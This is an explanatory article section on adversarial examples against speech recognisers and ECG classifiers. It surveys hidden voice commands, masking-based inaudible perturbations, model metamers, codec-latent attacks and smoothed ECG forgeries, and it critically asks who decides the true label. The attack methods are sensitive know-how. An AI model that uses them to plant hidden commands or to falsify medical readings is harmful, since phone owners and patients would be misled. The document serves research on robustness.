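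The comparison with adversarial training may also favour the denoiser. At every strength, AutoAttack, a collection of attacks designed to be stronger than PGD, did less damage to the defended classifier than PGD. This suggests the perturbations were not adapted to the defence, and Liu and colleagues report no attack that follows the gradient through both the denoiser and the classifier. Wen and colleagues' filter also looked effective until they included it in the attack.

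## What counts as adversarial in sound and medical recordings?

People can judge a sound by listening to it, which they cannot do with a radio signal. Their judgement depends on what researchers ask them to notice, and the criteria are nearly opposite for two well-known attacks on speech recognisers. Only specialists can judge heart recordings, and they may disagree.

### Two attacks on speech recognisers

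A sound file is a list of numbers, called samples, that record the air pressure at a microphone thousands of times a second. A speech recogniser turns these samples into text, so it works like a classifier whose labels are all possible sentences. The true label is the words people hear, unless stated otherwise.

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, looked for sounds that a phone would act on as commands but its owner would not understand. They defined the attack as finding a sound x in A for which f(x) = y, where f is the recogniser, y is the text of the command, and A is the set of sounds that people would not recognise as speech. This definition requires no original recording and sets no limit on the size of a change, so the sound can be loud and strange as long as nobody hears a command in it.

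In the black-box version, the researchers garbled a spoken command. They tried to keep the acoustic features that recognisers typically use and remove the others, which people may need. The table shows how often two phones recognised each command and how often a group of crowd workers understood it.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, garbled | People, normal | People, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
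| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The researchers had judged the garbled "call 911" unintelligible, but nearly everyone understood it. Attackers therefore can't reliably judge whether a sound belongs to A by listening to it themselves.

The white-box version used full knowledge of an open-source recogniser, CMU Sphinx, to build commands without a starting recording. Sphinx recognised one of these commands 82 of the 100 times it was played over a loudspeaker. Only one of 377 human transcriptions had the right meaning, compared with 74% for ordinary speech. When the garbled sound came between two spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) later reported that unintelligible audio worked against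 all 12 models it tested, seven of them proprietary.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, stayed closer to the original idea of a small change. They added a perturbation δ to a real recording x so that the speech recogniser DeepSpeech would return a sentence of their choice. Listeners should still hear the original words and, ideally, notice nothing else. The researchers had full access to the model, and the attack succeeded for all ten wrong sentences they tried with each of 100 recordings.

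They measured the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's peak, in decibels:

20 · log₁₀(max|δ| / max|x|)

The average was −31 dB, so the perturbation's peak was about a thirty-fifth of the recording's. Carlini and Wagner liken this to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. Unlike the hidden commands, these recordings stopped working when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone.

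The same method made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, with a louder perturbation of −20 dB on average. It could also keep speech out of the transcript, with a perturbation below −45 dB.

Carlini and Wagner compare hidden commands to fooling images, which are unrecognisable pictures that a classifier labels with confidence. But whether the phone mislabels a hidden command depends on what determines the true label. If listeners determine it, the phone is wrong, because they hear no words in the garbled "OK Google". If the sound's origin determines it, the phone is right, because the sound came from a recording of someone saying "OK Google". The phone's mistake is then obeying a command that its owner did not give. For perturbed speech, the true label is the original sentence by either standard.

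### Why a louder change can be harder to hear

The decibel limit used by Carlini and Wagner is a version of the L∞ norm, since it depends only on the largest change to any sample. Human hearing works differently, because a loud sound can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. *Dompteur* (2021) gives the example of a loud tone at 1 kHz, which raises the level that sounds at neighbouring frequencies must reach before people can hear them. Masking can also continue briefly after the loud sound stops, because the ear takes a moment to recover.

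Suppose a perturbation stays at 30 dB at one frequency. During a loud vowel, people might hear sounds at that frequency only above 50 dB, so the vowel hides the perturbation. In the pause that follows, they might hear anything above 10 dB, so the perturbation is easily audible. A waveform norm measures changes the same way in both moments, so a limit strict enough to keep changes inaudible in the pause also rules out much larger changes that the vowel would hide.

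Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, therefore replaced the norm with a masking limit. They divided each recording into overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second and estimated the masking threshold θ(k) at each frequency k. Their attack penalises the average of

max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

where p(k) is the perturbation's level in decibels. In the example, that frequency contributes 0 during the vowel and 20 in the pause. The final stage of the attack has no limit on the waveform at all.

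The attack fooled a recogniser called Lingvo on all 1,000 recordings tested. The researchers compared it with Carlini and Wagner's attack in three listening tests with 80 online recruits. They excluded three recruits for failing simple checks.

| Listeners' answer | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner | Masking limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard background noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
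| Called the clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Chose the original as more natural than the altered clip | 50% if guessing | 82% | 66% |

The masking limit clearly worked better. The difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant, but that does not prove the clips sound equally clean. Listeners who heard both clips could still tell them apart fairly often. A definition that requires an "imperceptible" change therefore needs to specify whether the listener also hears the original.

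None of these clips worked in simulated rooms with echoes. A stronger version succeeded about half the time there, but 83% of listeners heard noise in it, compared with 6% for unaltered clips in the same test.

### Sounds that only the network recognises

The garbled commands worked because recognisers and people use different parts of a sound. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied this difference directly in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activity inside a network as a natural sound or image.

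To make a metamer, the researchers ran a natural sound through a network and recorded the activations at one stage. They then adjusted white noise until it produced almost the same activations at that stage. Every later stage depends only on those activations, so the network gave the metamer the same label as the natural sound. The researchers did not optimise the metamer to be unrecognisable.

The team used two networks that recognise spoken words, each with a fixed model of the inner ear as its first stage. In the listening task, 20 people heard two-second clips and typed the word in the middle of each, choosing from 793 words. Random guessing would be right about 0.13% of the time.

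Metamers from early stages generally resembled the original sounds, and people could recognise them. People recognised far fewer metamers from late stages, which sounded like noise, although the networks still recognised the words. Ten image networks showed the same pattern in a task with 16 categories, where people did little better than chance on metamers from the last stages. Image networks trained without labels gave similar results, so training with labels was not the cause.

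Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to people in both sound and vision, while training with random noise of the same size did not. For sound, the benefit was larger when the attacks during training changed the output of the inner-ear model instead of the waveform. Even then, people recognised late-stage metamers less often than natural sounds. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant).

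A late-stage metamer contains all the evidence the network still uses at that stage to identify the word, but not the evidence people need. Carlini and Wagner's attack does the reverse by changing the network's answer while people still hear the same words.

Much of this evidence is meaningful to only one network. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary image network, and the metamers that were hard for people to recognise were mostly hard for other networks too. The metamers therefore differ from the non-robust features described earlier, which a second network can learn and use.

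Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by matching the activations of several image networks at once. Convolutional networks produced recognisable late-stage metamers, although recognition was tested using other networks rather than people. Adversarially trained transformers produced metamers that looked natural but scored low on recognition.

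The search starts from white noise, so it may find noise-like metamers more easily than others. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that the search does not sample all metamers evenly. Their results show that networks accept sounds that people cannot recognise, but not what share of the accepted sounds are unrecognisable.

### Does a codec keep an attack realistic?

An attacker who wants realistic audio can search the latent space of a neural audio codec instead of changing samples directly. The codec's encoder compresses a recording into a list of numbers called a latent, and its decoder turns the latent back into sound. In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) trained a network to add a perturbation to the latent. The attack takes less than 7 milliseconds per clip, which is fast enough for live audio.

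The table shows how often the attack produced any wrong label and how often it produced a label the attacker chose. The last column shows how often an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's method produced the chosen label.

| Task | Accuracy without attack | Any wrong label | Chosen label | Chosen label, Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 98.4% | 96.6% | 77.7% | 66.2% |
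| City sounds | 86.2% | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| City scenes | 76.7% | 100% | 94.1% | 96.7% |
| Speaker identity | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 82.6% |

The researchers argue that moving through the latent space changes a sound's content without audible faults, but they report no listening test or measure of sound quality. They let each latent value change by up to 2, but that limit doesn't show how different the result sounds. It is also unclear how often the true label stayed the same, since a spoken "yes" might have become a "no" to human listeners too. Speaker identity is different because the true label is the person who spoke, however convincing the imitation.

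The codec does little to keep the search within the data distribution, because a general-purpose codec has to reproduce all kinds of sound, including static and half-finished words. The attack also changes the latent before the rounding step that does much of the compression, so the codec may be unable to store the altered latent.

The latent is also not clearly more compact than the waveform at that point. It has about one time step for every 320 samples, but each step contains many numbers. If each step contains 1,024, as the width of the attack network's layers suggests, the latent has about 3.2 numbers for every sample, so it is hardly a thin manifold of natural sounds.

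*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) gives a better reason to work in latent space. Ordinary waveform attacks fail under compression because it removes parts of the sound they depend on. The paper's attack also limits its perturbations in a codec's latent space, and they can survive real compression. But surviving compression doesn't show that the resulting sound is typical of real recordings.

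### Making a false heartbeat look plausible

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage over time. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a network that sorts ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), other rhythms and noise. Ordinary PGD gave the trace square steps that a heart would not produce. PGD treats each voltage sample separately, so it can push one up and the next down.

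Han and colleagues therefore replaced each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, a perturbation that alternates between 10 and −10 becomes zero everywhere, while a constant 10 stays at 10. Because smoothing a finished attack could erase it, they built the smoothing into the search for slow changes that would still fool the network. They averaged the results of five smoothing widths, from 5 to 19 samples.

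The attack changed the network's answer for 74% of the ECGs it had classified correctly. Two clinicians compared 250 pairs of original and altered traces and judged that both traces belonged to the same class in an average of 246.5 pairs.

The clinicians also tried to pick out the altered trace in 100 pairs. They were right 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% for the smooth attack, on which the heart-rhythm specialist scored 65% and the other clinician 59%. The paper's claim that the smooth examples are indistinguishable from the originals is too strong. If each clinician judged 100 pairs, two people guessing would reach a 62% average less than once in a thousand tries.

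These results are for digital files. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) tested an attack with real hardware, and the attack succeeded only three to five times in 40 attempts.

Networks that decode electrical signals from the brain can also fail badly without an attacker. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) tested such networks on data from nine people. Strong sensor noise, missing channels and interference in particular frequency bands reduced accuracy about as much as PGD attacks did. The paper added these faults after the signals had been cleaned and rescaled, so it did not test a real device. Strong noise may also destroy so much of the information in a signal that no decoder could reliably give the right answer.

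### Who decides the true label?

Han and colleagues asked whether two traces belonged to the same class rather than asking for a diagnosis. This gets around disagreement about diagnoses, because two clinicians who would diagnose a trace differently can still agree that a small change makes no difference. But it shows only that the true label stayed the same, not that the original label was right. According to *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, noise causes both clinicians and networks to make mistakes, and datasets can also contain wrong labels.

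*ECGadv* (2019) used a stricter test, in which cardiologists had to read and label each trace instead of comparing a pair. They saw 12 original traces and 36 altered versions in random order, and gave every altered trace the same label as its original, though the sample was small.

If specialists disagree, researchers can take a majority vote, but one changed opinion can reverse a close vote. Suppose three of five cardiologists see atrial fibrillation in a trace and two see a normal rhythm. After a slight change to the trace, one of the three switches to "normal", and so does the classifier. The classifier now matches the new majority but not the original label, so the changed trace is adversarial under the corrupted-instance definition but not under the error-region definition.

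For some conditions, an ultrasound scan or a blood test can supply the true label, whatever cardiologists see in the ECG. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes networks that use ECGs to detect such conditions, including a weakly pumping heart and high potassium, which doctors do not traditionally diagnose that way. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) attacks a network of this kind by changing a latent, and argues that this keeps the ECG plausible. As with sound, a plausible decoder output is not necessarily a typical recording.

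A label from another test describes the patient's condition, which can differ from what the trace shows. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) wanted a single perturbation that would work on many patients. Changes of about 10 microvolts were too small because heartbeats vary so much from person to person, so they used larger, smooth changes that imitate signs of disease and are meant to mislead clinicians too. If a cardiologist diagnoses disease from a healthy person's altered ECG and a classifier gives the same result, both may be correct about the trace but wrong about the patient.

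A hospital cannot detect a good enough forgery from the recording alone, as with a perfectly imitated radio signal. It would need a second test, or proof that nobody had altered the recording since the device made it. Han and colleagues recommend such proof for systems that collect and analyse this kind of data.
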